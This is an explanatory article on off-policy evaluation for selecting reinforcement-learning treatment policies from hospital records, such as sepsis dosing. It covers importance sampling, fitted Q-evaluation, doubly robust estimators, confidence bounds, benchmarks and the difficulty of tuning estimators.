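# Choosing Policies by Off-Policy Evaluation in Safety-Critical Settings

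## Why a new policy is judged from old records

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a set of statistical methods that estimate how well a decision rule would perform, using records collected under a different rule. Its main purpose is to judge a new rule before anyone acts on it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol, patient diagnosis and the control of neural prostheses among the applications that safety concerns hold back, along with milder cases such as news recommendation and marketing.

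A hospital might train several dosing policies on its past records of sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, and then have to decide whether to use one of them on patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, worked through this problem with the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours the doctors decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Sorting each dose into five levels gives 25 possible actions.

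A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of each action. The behaviour policy is the one in use when the records were made, here the combined practice of the hospital's doctors. The target policy, which some papers call the "evaluation policy", is the new one the hospital wants to evaluate. Each patient's stay is one episode, with no reward until the end, when survival brings +100 and death −100. The total reward of an episode is its return, and the value of a policy is its expected return, the average over the patients who would be treated under it. Many studies also discount rewards, shrinking them a little for each step they lie in the future. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an average stay of 13 steps and the 21% mortality in these records, the doctors' policy has a value of about 0.95^13 × (79 − 21) ≈ 30.

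The hospital's candidates come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed set of records without trying any action in the world. There are several candidates because the algorithms leave many choices open, including hyperparameters, which are settings that someone fixes before the algorithm runs. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, used the records of one Michigan hospital to learn a policy for giving loop diuretics, drugs that draw excess fluid out of the body. Their hyperparameters included the number of groups into which the software sorted patients' conditions (from 20 to 160) and the threshold below which a decision counted as unimportant and the policy left it to the clinician.

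Such settings can change the treatment a patient would get. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their sepsis patients' measurements into 100 groups, learned a policy, and then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The later policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Offline policy selection means choosing one policy from a set like this using only recorded data. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) uses the term for choosing between whole algorithms as well as between their hyperparameters.

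Outside medicine, choosing a policy is usually simple. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the standard method as running each policy in its environment and measuring how much reward it collects. A bad policy tested this way in a video game wastes some computing time, but one tested on a hospital ward can injure the patients it treats.

Bad versions are a real possibility. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment and many died anyway, so aggressive treatment has a poor estimated return. Almost none went untreated, so the records lack the bad outcomes that would lower the estimate for no treatment. In another experiment, they let the algorithm decide only when to intubate. It recommended intubation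 noticeably more often than clinicians did because it had no other way to respond to a patient in trouble. The excess disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

Even a hospital willing to accept the risk would have too few patients to test many policies. Detecting a fall in mortality from 21% to 18%, with the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, takes about 2,700 patients on each policy. At that rate, the whole sepsis cohort would have been enough to compare seven versions. A realistic simulator would solve the problem, but *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, on controlling blood pressure during surgery, used OPE because none existed. Published research is of limited help. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* points out that most papers on offline reinforcement learning avoid the problem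 by reporting results for the best hyperparameters.

The main ways to estimate a target policy's performance from existing records are importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). Importance sampling reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely it is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. FQE uses repeated regression to learn to predict the target policy's future return. Both depend on overlap, the extent to which the records contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce.

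### Screening, ranking and certifying

How good an estimate has to be depends on what the hospital does with it.

Screening removes plainly bad policies before anyone spends more effort on them, and rough estimates are often good enough for this. If the doctors' policy has a value of 30 and a candidate's true value is −20, an estimate that is off by 25 points still places the candidate below the doctors' policy. Screening can lose an opportunity by discarding a good policy, while keeping a bad one creates some further work, provided that another check follows.

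Screening fails when the estimation error favours bad policies, and sepsis records can produce this kind of error. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critical patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so importance sampling gives these patients' recorded episodes weights close to zero. Most of the deaths are in those episodes, so the estimate nearly excludes them and the policy looks excellent. Gottesman and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they estimated the values of four policies: their learned one, the doctors', one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. The median estimates were fairly close together and the spreads were wide, so even the random policy was hard to rule out.

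To identify the best candidate policy, the estimates only have to put the candidates in the right order. Adding 40 points to every estimate would leave the same policy on top, and swapping two candidates of nearly equal value does little harm. Errors matter when they differ between candidates, for instance when the policy that departs furthest from the doctors' practice is also the most overestimated. This fits a finding in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that policies are easier to evaluate and rank when the algorithm encourages them to stay close to the behaviour policy.

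Certifying a policy means establishing that it is at least as good as current practice. This compares the policy's estimated score with a number from outside the set of candidates, so an error of 40 points shared by all the candidates would invalidate the comparison. Gottesman and colleagues computed one estimate from a model fitted to the records, which gave their learned policy a score of about 70. The calculation that gives the doctors 30 would give a policy under which nobody died only about 51 over a stay of average length. An estimator this optimistic might still rank the candidates sensibly, but every one of them would appear to beat the doctors.

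Underestimating and overestimating a policy also have different consequences. If the hospital underestimates a good policy, patients keep receiving their current care, which causes no new injury but is a real loss if the policy would have saved lives. If it overestimates a bad policy, the hospital uses it on patients. A single best guess gives no protection against this, so *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) treats a high predicted value as insufficient and requires a lower bound with a confidence level set in advance. A 95% lower confidence bound is a number computed from the records by a procedure whose result would be at or below the true value for at least 95% of data sets gathered in the same way.

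### The deployment argument

A new policy may be deployed if its 95% lower confidence bound exceeds the value of current practice. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a typical way to apply this idea. The hospital would compute each candidate's bound by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from the estimate, pick the candidate with the highest bound, and keep the behaviour policy if no bound exceeds its value. Under a normal approximation, the multiple for 95% is about 1.64. A candidate with an estimate of 45 and a standard error of 7 has a bound of 33.5, which exceeds the doctors' value of 30, so it passes. With a standard error of 10, the same estimate gives a bound of 28.6, and the candidate fails.

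The value of current practice is easier to estimate than that of a new policy, because the records show directly what happened under it. It is still an estimate, so a careful analysis gives an interval for the difference between the two policies. Lee and colleagues did this for a diuretic policy that departed from the clinicians' majority choice in only 2 of 60 patient states. Among hospitalisations that passed through those states, they estimated that the policy would cut mortality from 3.8% to 2.2%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.7.

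Specialists do not always grant the step from a favourable estimate to a better decision-maker. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to find when to start vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor, in septic shock; ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025) gives its training data as 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* reported 19% lower odds of death in hospital with earlier use, and in the same article the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah denied that the study shows reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at making these decisions. Whether she or a more enthusiastic reader is right about a given policy depends on what the deployment argument takes for granted. It has four premises:

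1. The bound holds as often as stated.
2. Whoever chose the policy fixed it before consulting the records behind the bound.
3. Value captures the harm that matters.
4. The records describe the decisions correctly, and deployment will resemble them.

The first premise concerns the statistics. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared several ways of computing a lower bound in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). One method makes no false assumptions, but its bound is usually so conservative that few policies pass. The others use approximations to get tighter bounds, which can fail more often than the stated 5% for some kinds of data. Lee and colleagues' interval is also approximate, because they computed it by resampling their test records 1,000 times.

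The premise that the policy came first is easy to break without noticing. If a hospital tests two policies on the same records and is ready to deploy either, it has two chances of a false pass, and Thomas and colleagues note that the error rate can then double, from 5% to 10%. Taking the highest of many bounds, as in the procedure above, has the same defect. In practice, the number of candidates is much larger than two. Imperial College London's *The AI Clinician*, on a sepsis-dosing policy, describes code that builds 500 models, selects the best policy by OPE on one set of validation records and tests it on a second database. The winning score on the first set is partly luck, so a bound would have to come from the second database. Lee and colleagues made all their choices on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and kept those from 2019 for the final evaluation.

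The third premise is about what the reward leaves out. A reward that depends only on survival is as high for a patient who leaves hospital with failed kidneys as for one who recovers fully. Averaging can also hide harm. If a policy saves three patients in a thousand who would have died under current practice, but kills two others who would have lived, it still has a higher value than current practice. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues argue that measures of the worst outcomes are more appropriate than expected return for safety-critical uses such as automated healthcare. Even a perfectly computed bound on value does not measure those outcomes.

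The last premise requires the records to contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Otherwise, the comparison confuses the effect of a drug with the reasons for giving it. Sicker patients, for example, get more treatment and die more often, so an analysis that leaves out how sick they were will make treatment appear to cause deaths. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical check on the data can confirm that everything relevant is there, so people who know the disease have to judge. The premise also requires the ward to stay much as it was. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become approximate once conditions change. In the diuretic study, 5.2% of patients admitted in the development years died, compared with 6.2% of those admitted in 2019, although the hospital and entry criteria were the same.

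If all four premises hold, the 5% limits how often a policy worse than current practice passes the test, not the share of deployed policies that are worse. Suppose 100 hospitals each test one policy, and 90 of the policies are slightly worse than current practice while 10 are better. Up to four or five of the worse ones pass. If half of the better ones also pass, close to half of the policies that reach patients are worse than what they replaced, even though the bounds held as often as stated. Thomas and colleagues use "safe" in a related sense, to describe what someone can justifiably believe about a policy from the data rather than a property of the policy itself.

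## How the estimate is computed

A lower confidence bound starts from an estimate of the target policy's value, which can come from reweighting, prediction, or a combination of the two.

The estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is how much the estimates scatter from one data set to the next, and it shrinks as records accumulate. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate over many data sets, and it can persist however many records there are. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, judge estimators by mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. By that measure, a slightly biased estimator can be better than an unbiased one with high variance.

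A small example shows where each kind of error comes from. A hospital has 1,000 patient records with three treatment decisions in each. The target policy specifies one action for each situation, and clinicians chose that action 10% of the time at every decision. As in the sepsis study, the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, but here it is not discounted. Suppose 80% of patients would survive under the target policy. Its true value is then 60, which the hospital has to estimate.

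### Importance sampling

Let π(a|s) be the probability that the target policy takes action a in situation s, and b(a|s) the probability that the behaviour policy does. For the decision at step t, their ratio is

ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

The weight W of an episode is the product of these ratios over all its decisions. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each episode's return G by its weight and averages over the n episodes:

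V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the actions and the probabilities of the patient's responses to them. The responses depend on the treatment and not on which policy chose it, so their probabilities cancel when we divide the episode's probability under one policy by its probability under the other. Importance sampling therefore needs no model of the disease, but it does need the behaviour policy's probability for every recorded action.

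In the example, a record has a weight of zero if the clinicians departed from the target policy even once, because the target policy would never have produced it. A record matches the target policy at all three decisions with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the hospital can expect one match among 1,000 records. A matching record has a weight of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

With one matching record, that patient's outcome decides the estimate. If the patient survived, the estimate is 1,000 × 100 / 1,000 = 100, and if the patient died, it is −100. In 37% of data sets there is no matching record and the estimate is 0. Two matching survivors would give 200. No policy can score above 100, but about one data set in six produces an estimate above that limit. Over many data sets the estimates average 60, the policy's true value, so importance sampling is unbiased. But the hospital has only one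 data set, and the error in a single estimate typically comes from variance.

The number of usable records falls tenfold with each added decision:

| Decisions per record | Weight of a matching record | Matching records expected | Chance of no match | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | practically 0% | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | below 0.01% | 32 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 100 |
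| 4 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1,000 |

To bring the standard error for three decisions down to 10, the hospital would need 100,000 records. Closer agreement between the policies helps, but long stays still rarely match the target policy at every decision. If the doctors in the sepsis study had chosen a target policy's dose half the time, a stay of 13 decisions would match it throughout with probability 1 in 8,192. If every stay were that long, only two or three of the 19,275 patients would count toward the estimate.

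Per-decision importance sampling is a refinement that uses the fact that a reward cannot depend on decisions made after it. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point. With Wₜ for the product of the first t ratios and γ for the discount factor, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Wᵢ,ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

This version needs the same information as the ordinary one and is also unbiased. In the example, both give the same estimate because the only reward comes at the end. If the hospital also scored each patient's blood pressure after every decision, the first score would draw on about 100 matching records, the second on 10 and the third on one. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, the variance of this version can still easily grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

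Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂ = Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ

The result is a weighted average of the patients' observed returns, so it cannot lie outside their range. In the example, it is the average return of the matching records, and it is undefined if no records match. A per-decision form applies the same division at each step. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* reports that practitioners regard this form as the most practical of the family for a single best estimate.

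The division introduces a bias that vanishes only as the number of records grows. With a single record of non-zero weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is the outcome observed under the behaviour policy. Thomas and Brunskill describe an estimator with the same kind of weights, whose expected value starts at the behaviour policy's value and moves towards the target policy's value as records accumulate. This is awkward for a safety decision because a policy worse than current practice will tend to look closer to current practice than it is.

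All these versions require knowing b(a|s). In a randomised trial the investigators set these probabilities, but in a hospital an analyst has to estimate them from the records. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) trained a model to imitate the clinicians and then mixed in 5% uniformly random choice, which keeps the estimated probabilities away from zero. Small errors in these estimates multiply across decisions. If the clinicians' true probability is 10% but the model gives 8%, the weight of a three-decision match is 1,953 instead of 1,000, and the ordinary estimate nearly doubles. The weighted version is unaffected here because the same error applies to every matching record and cancels in the division, but errors that differ between patients do not cancel.

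### Overlap and effective sample size

At a minimum, overlap requires the behaviour policy to sometimes take every action that the target policy might take in the same situation: if b(a|s) = 0, then π(a|s) = 0. A hospital protocol that always prescribes one treatment violates this condition for any policy that might prescribe another, and reweighting can't make up for the missing outcomes. The degree of overlap also matters. The earlier example meets the minimum condition, since 10% is more than zero, but still leaves the hospital with only one usable record.

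Theorists use a concentrability coefficient to measure how poorly the records cover the situations that the target policy would reach, with larger values meaning poorer coverage. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that large values raise the amount of data needed, even when the problem is otherwise simple. When the coefficient is infinite, an algorithm cannot reliably learn a better policy without further assumptions.

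A more practical diagnostic is the effective sample size, which expresses how many equally weighted records would carry about as much information as the unequally weighted ones:

ESS = (Σᵢ Wᵢ)² / Σᵢ Wᵢ²

If all 1,000 weights are equal, the result is 1,000. In the three-decision example, the result is the number of matching records, which is usually one or two if there are any.

The effective sample size can become very small even when two policies differ only moderately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests estimators on a simulated family-support programme in which each decision is whether to make an extra visit. When a family is at the middle of the five levels of functioning, the behaviour policy visits with probability 0.4 and the target policy with probability 0.1. The ratio for a single decision is therefore 0.25 if a visit is made and 1.5 if not. The average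 of its square is 1.375, which compounds to about 163 over 16 decisions for a family that stays at that level. The effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by this figure, so 500 such records would have an effective sample size of about three.

A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an importance-sampling estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable. Suppose clinicians treated all 1,000 patients and the target policy would treat a random half. Every record then has a weight of 0.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000, although the records contain no untreated patients. Weighted importance sampling would therefore estimate that the target policy has the same value as the clinicians' policy. An analyst can catch this case by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here.

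The formula also does not use outcomes, so it does not reflect how much returns vary among the heavily weighted patients. It assumes that the estimated behaviour probabilities are correct. It does not apply to FQE, which has no weights, although poor overlap harms FQE too.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and model-based estimation

FQE predicts a policy's return instead of searching for matching records. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced it to check whether a learned policy satisfies constraints such as safe driving. FQE splits the episodes into single steps, each with a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. It then learns a function Q(s, a) that predicts the return from taking action a in situation s and following the target policy afterwards.

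The learning takes place in rounds, starting from an arbitrary function Q₀. In round k, FQE computes for each recorded step the target

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ, π(s′ᵢ))

which is the reward that followed plus the previous round's prediction for the next situation, assuming that the target policy acts there. An ordinary regression then finds the function Qₖ whose predictions Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) come closest to these targets in squared error. After the last round, the estimate is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' starting situations. If the target policy chooses at random, an average over its actions takes the place of π(s).

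FQE needs no behaviour probabilities, which is an advantage with hospital records. However, it requires a description of each situation that contains everything relevant to the future, and a class of functions rich enough to represent the true Q. If either is missing, the estimate is biased.

Suppose, in the three-decision example, that the records describe all patients identically at each decision. About 100 patients received the target policy's action at the third decision. If 80 of them survived, the first round assigns that action a value of 60, and the next two rounds carry that value back to the first decision. The standard error is about 8, compared with 100 for importance sampling, because FQE uses 100 outcomes instead of one.

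But 99 of those 100 patients would have received some other action at an earlier decision. FQE joins the later part of their records to the earlier part of other patients' records. This assumes that the recorded description captures everything the earlier treatment did. Suppose instead that the target policy's first two actions cause kidney damage that nobody measured, and that only half of the patients treated under the policy throughout would survive. The policy's true value is then 0, but FQE still returns about 60. With a million records, FQE would return the same estimate with a smaller standard error.

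A more detailed description of the patients reduces this risk but leaves less data for each kind of patient. If the hospital sorts patients into 100 equal groups, each group has ten patients at each decision, and in about 35% of the groups none of them received the target policy's action. FQE still requires a prediction for those cases, so the regression extrapolates from other groups or other actions. The extrapolation depends on the network and the other settings, and the output doesn't show whether a prediction is based on a hundred patients or none. With the sepsis records, if the regression applied the good outcomes of milder, untreated cases to the sickest patients, withholding their treatment would look safe.

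Model-based estimation relies on prediction in a different form. The analyst fits one model of how patients respond, P̂(s′|s, a), and another of the rewards, R̂(s, a), and then works out how the target policy would fare in the resulting simulated world. Starting from the final decision and going backwards, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s, a) V(s′), summing over s′

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a), summing over a

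where V is the value of being in a situation and is zero once the episode has ended. One can also run many simulated patients through the model and average their returns, as *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* did. Behaviour probabilities are again unnecessary. When the situations are few and the records contain each situation and action often enough, the variance is low and the bias negligible. Real problems have far more situations than that, and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* points out that the bias from an inadequate model is generally hard to quantify from the data. The implausibly high score of the learned sepsis policy came from a model of this kind.

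### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator begins with a prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it. Given predictions Q̂ and V̂ from FQE or a fitted model, it works backwards through each episode:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + γ DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The term in brackets is how much better or worse events turned out than predicted. The estimate of the policy's value is the average of DR₁ over all episodes. If the predictions are all zero, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

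The estimator is called doubly robust because it can be right in two ways. Thomas and Brunskill explain that it stays unbiased if the behaviour probabilities are known, even with a poor model, and that it tends to have low error if the model is accurate, even with the wrong probabilities. A hospital can't be sure that it meets either condition. The records used for the corrections must also not have been used to produce the target policy or the predictions. Evaluators usually ensure this by splitting the records, which leaves fewer matching ones for the corrections.

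Suppose the predictions in the example are exactly right, so that Q̂ and V̂ are 60 at every step under the target policy. Each record that departs from the target policy at any of the three decisions then contributes 60. If one fully matching patient survived, the outcome exceeded the prediction by 40, the weight multiplies this difference by 1,000, and the average over all records rises from 60 to 100. If that patient died, the average falls to −100. Even with perfect predictions, the standard error is 80, only a fifth lower than with ordinary importance sampling.

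Predicting the average outcome correctly does not remove the random variation in individual outcomes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* proves that good predictions remove the variance from the random choice of actions, but the variance from patients' responses remains, and the weights still magnify it. The doubly robust estimator is most useful where outcomes are fairly predictable and the policies overlap well.

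Thomas and Brunskill proposed two ways to reduce the remaining variance. The weighted doubly robust estimator divides by the sum of the weights, as weighted importance sampling does, and has the same kind of bias. Their MAGIC estimator blends this with a purely model-based estimate in proportions chosen to minimise the estimated mean squared error. In their simulations, MAGIC's error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

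### Tests against a known answer

To test an estimator, researchers need the true value of the target policy, which they can rarely determine from real records. *APRIL* (2025) defines the standard measure of accuracy, root mean squared error (RMSE), as the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. For its tests on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, it trains a target policy to imitate the treatment decisions in one subgroup of patients and uses that subgroup's average outcome as the policy's approximate true value. This restricts the test to policies that resemble what doctors already do. To test policies that differ more from current practice, researchers use simulations, where they can run each policy and measure its return.

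In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, ranging from small abstract graphs and grid worlds to a driving game with image inputs. They obtained the true values by running each target policy 10,000 times. No method was consistently the best. MAGIC with FQE predictions came within 10% of the best method for the same conditions most often, in 30% of cases, followed by plain FQE with 23.7%.

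The benchmark's detailed results mostly agree with the arithmetic above. Weighted importance sampling was usually more accurate than the unweighted form. When the experimenters removed information from the descriptions of situations, methods that combine prediction with reweighting did much better than pure prediction, as the kidney example would suggest. Estimating the behaviour policy could reverse that advantage when data were scarce. A hospital often has both incomplete descriptions and unknown behaviour probabilities, so the results give it reasons to choose either kind of method.

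Some results contradicted common belief. Voloshin and colleagues started with short episodes and similar policies, then made the problem harder in two ways that raised the largest possible weight equally. Lengthening the episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while increasing the difference between the policies at each decision made them about 100 times less accurate. Model-based estimation, perhaps the most common prediction method, was one of the least accurate prediction methods in complex environments, because errors in the simulated responses accumulate from step to step. In the driving game, which had 1,000 steps per episode, no prediction method convincingly beat the average of the recorded returns.

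The three inventors of FQE wrote the benchmark with a co-inventor of the doubly robust estimator. They published their software, so others can check the rankings. A larger limitation for medicine is that FQE's good results come from tests that met the minimum condition for overlap, in which every behaviour policy gave some probability to every action the target policy might take. Voloshin and colleagues list missing overlap and unrecorded reasons for decisions as problems for future study. Most of the test environments also responded to actions deterministically, unlike patients.

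*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, NeurIPS 2024) is a medical test that uses a simulator of long-term care. Each simulated patient has one of 16 hidden disease states, shows eight symptoms and can receive up to eight courses of treatment, each chosen from 16 options. Remission earns a large reward and an adverse event brings an equally large penalty, on a scale where the best possible return is 100. The records came from a simulated randomised trial that favoured the treatments with better average results.

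Hargrave and colleagues trained policies with seven learning algorithms in eight versions of the simulator, four times each. They measured the true value of every policy over 1,000 simulated patients and compared it with estimates from a separate set of 131,072 recorded episodes. That set has about 45 times as many patients as the largest real trial of this design. The five OPE methods were the four kinds of importance sampling and a simple regression that predicts returns at each step.

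The table gives the RMSE for four of the seven algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded decisions, and AWAC also stays close to them. DQN and CQL, which learn the value of each action, departed further from those decisions.

| Estimator | Behaviour cloning | AWAC | DQN | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 2.3 | 4.3 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
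| Per-decision | 2.3 | 4.4 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision | 6.7 | 8.4 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Simple regression | 12.3 | 11.8 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

The policies from behaviour cloning and AWAC had average true returns of 18.5 and 17.1, well below the 39.3 of the simulated standard of care. Those from DQN and CQL averaged 75.2 and 78.0. The estimates were thus accurate for policies that did worse than the standard of care, but poor for the better policies that a hospital might consider. The simple regression estimated returns above the maximum of 100 for every DQN and CQL policy. Across the seven algorithms, the accuracy of OPE closely followed how likely each policy was to repeat the recorded action.

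The three-decision example helps explain why so many records were not enough. If the simulated trial had chosen uniformly among the 16 treatments, a deterministic policy would match 512 of the 131,072 records over two decisions, 32 over three and two over four. Patients whom the policy cures quickly would be well represented in the estimate, but those for whom one treatment after another fails would usually be missing.

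Hargrave and colleagues conclude that existing OPE methods do not give reliable estimates even in a simplified clinic, and that the methods would probably do no better in the real world. The evidence is strong for the methods they tested. They expect other methods to have the same problems, but they did not test this. Their study did not include FQE or a doubly robust estimator, and the regression they used was cruder than FQE. Weighted importance sampling did much better than the other methods on the strongest policies, but its RMSE of about 11 is still too large to settle a close comparison with current practice.

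Both benchmarks are some years old, and later work has only partly updated them. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) tested a new learning method in the EpiCare simulator, with the caution that it cannot replace clinical validation. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, found that studies still evaluate policies inconsistently and called for a standard OPE benchmark. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compared seven estimators against exactly computed values, but in a world with only five situations and two actions.

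*Position* (2024), a critical study of learned treatment policies, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The algorithms' apparent performance changed considerably with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers defined situations, actions and rewards. In some experiments, random policies scored higher than learned ones.

One common response is to report several estimates side by side. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* gives four for each policy: model-based, FQE, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate measurements would be, because the doubly robust estimate reuses the FQE predictions and all four come from the same hospital records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement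 Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore recommends treating agreement as a diagnostic and still examining the assumptions the estimators share.

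## Choosing the settings of the estimator

Hospitals can use OPE to choose the settings of a learning algorithm, but OPE methods have settings too. FQE needs a network size and a training length, for instance, and importance sampling often needs a limit on large weights. Checking which settings give the most accurate estimates requires the true value of the target policy, which is what the hospital is trying to find out. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, sees no apparent reason why choosing the settings with another layer of evaluation should be easier than the original problem.

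### What the settings change

Most settings trade bias against variance:

| Estimator | Setting | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Clipping threshold for weights | Little variance, estimates pulled towards zero | Little bias, large variance |
| Importance sampling | Flexibility of the behaviour-policy model | Biased weights, because different patients look alike | Erratic weights, because the model fits chance |
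| FQE | Network size or function class | Bias, because the true Q is out of reach | Variance and unpredictable extrapolation |
| FQE | Number of rounds | Late outcomes missing from the estimate | Regression errors can build up |
| Doubly robust | Largest weight that still gets a correction | Relies on the prediction and its bias | Full corrections, with their variance |

Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold M with M. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, report that the threshold should in theory be proportional to the square root of the number of records. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 records of three decisions each, a matching record has a weight of 1,000 and the target policy's true value is 60. A threshold of √1,000 ≈ 32 reduces the standard error from 100 to about 3, but also reduces the average estimate from 60 to about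 2. The RMSE still improves from 100 to 58, so an analyst who judged by mean squared error would prefer the clipped estimator.

However, a policy under which 80% of patients died would have a true value of −60 and an average clipped estimate of about −2. The standard error is 3, so the hospital could hardly tell this policy from the good one. Clipping pulls every estimate towards zero, which makes the worst policies look better than they are when a death counts as −100. Some lower confidence bounds use a similar threshold.

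A model of the behaviour policy can also distort the weights if it is flexible enough to memorise the records, because it then gives every recorded action a probability close to 1. The weight of a matching record falls from 1,000 to about 1, and the ordinary estimate drops almost to zero. Mixing some random choice into the model in effect sets another clipping threshold. With 25 possible actions, a 5% mixture gives each action a probability of at least 0.2%, so the ratio for a single decision can never exceed 500.

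The number of rounds matters in FQE because each round carries the rewards back by one decision. If the three-decision calculation starts from zero and stops after two rounds, the estimate at the first decision is still zero. With a discount factor of 0.95, even 50 rounds of perfect regression can leave an error of nearly 8% of the largest possible value. More rounds do not always help, because each regression inherits the errors of the one before. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that FQE often diverged when applied to policies trained with CQL.

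### Why ordinary validation fails

In most machine learning, an analyst holds back some records and checks which settings give the best predictions for them. This works for a model of mortality under current care, because the outcomes of the held-back patients are known. But nobody treated those patients under the target policy, so their outcomes do not show that policy's value.

The records do allow a check of whether a function's predictions are consistent from one step to the next. The true Q satisfies the Bellman equation

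Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))]

where E is the average over the rewards and next situations that can follow action a in situation s. The Bellman error of a candidate function is the left side minus the right. If it is zero everywhere, the candidate is the true Q. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the same difference for a single recorded step, Q(s, a) − r − γ Q(s′, π(s′)), with the one next situation that actually followed.

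For a given situation and action, the TD error averages out to the Bellman error. It is therefore tempting to choose the candidate with the smallest mean squared TD error on held-back records. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write out why this goes wrong:

mean squared TD error = mean squared Bellman error + average variance of r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

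The variance term depends on the candidate. A function that predicts similar values for very different patients has a small variance term and can be selected for that reason.

Suppose a treatment leaves half of the patients stable and half critical, and 90% of the stable patients and 10% of the critical ones then survive. If survival is worth +100 and death −100, with no discounting, the true values are 80 for stable patients, −80 for critical ones and 0 at the start. A second candidate gives critical patients a value of 0, as if half of them survived, and therefore gives the start a value of 40.

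| | True function | Optimistic function |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | 40 |
| Squared TD error, first step | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Squared TD error, second step | 3,600 | 6,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,400 |
| Total squared Bellman error | 0 | 3,200 |

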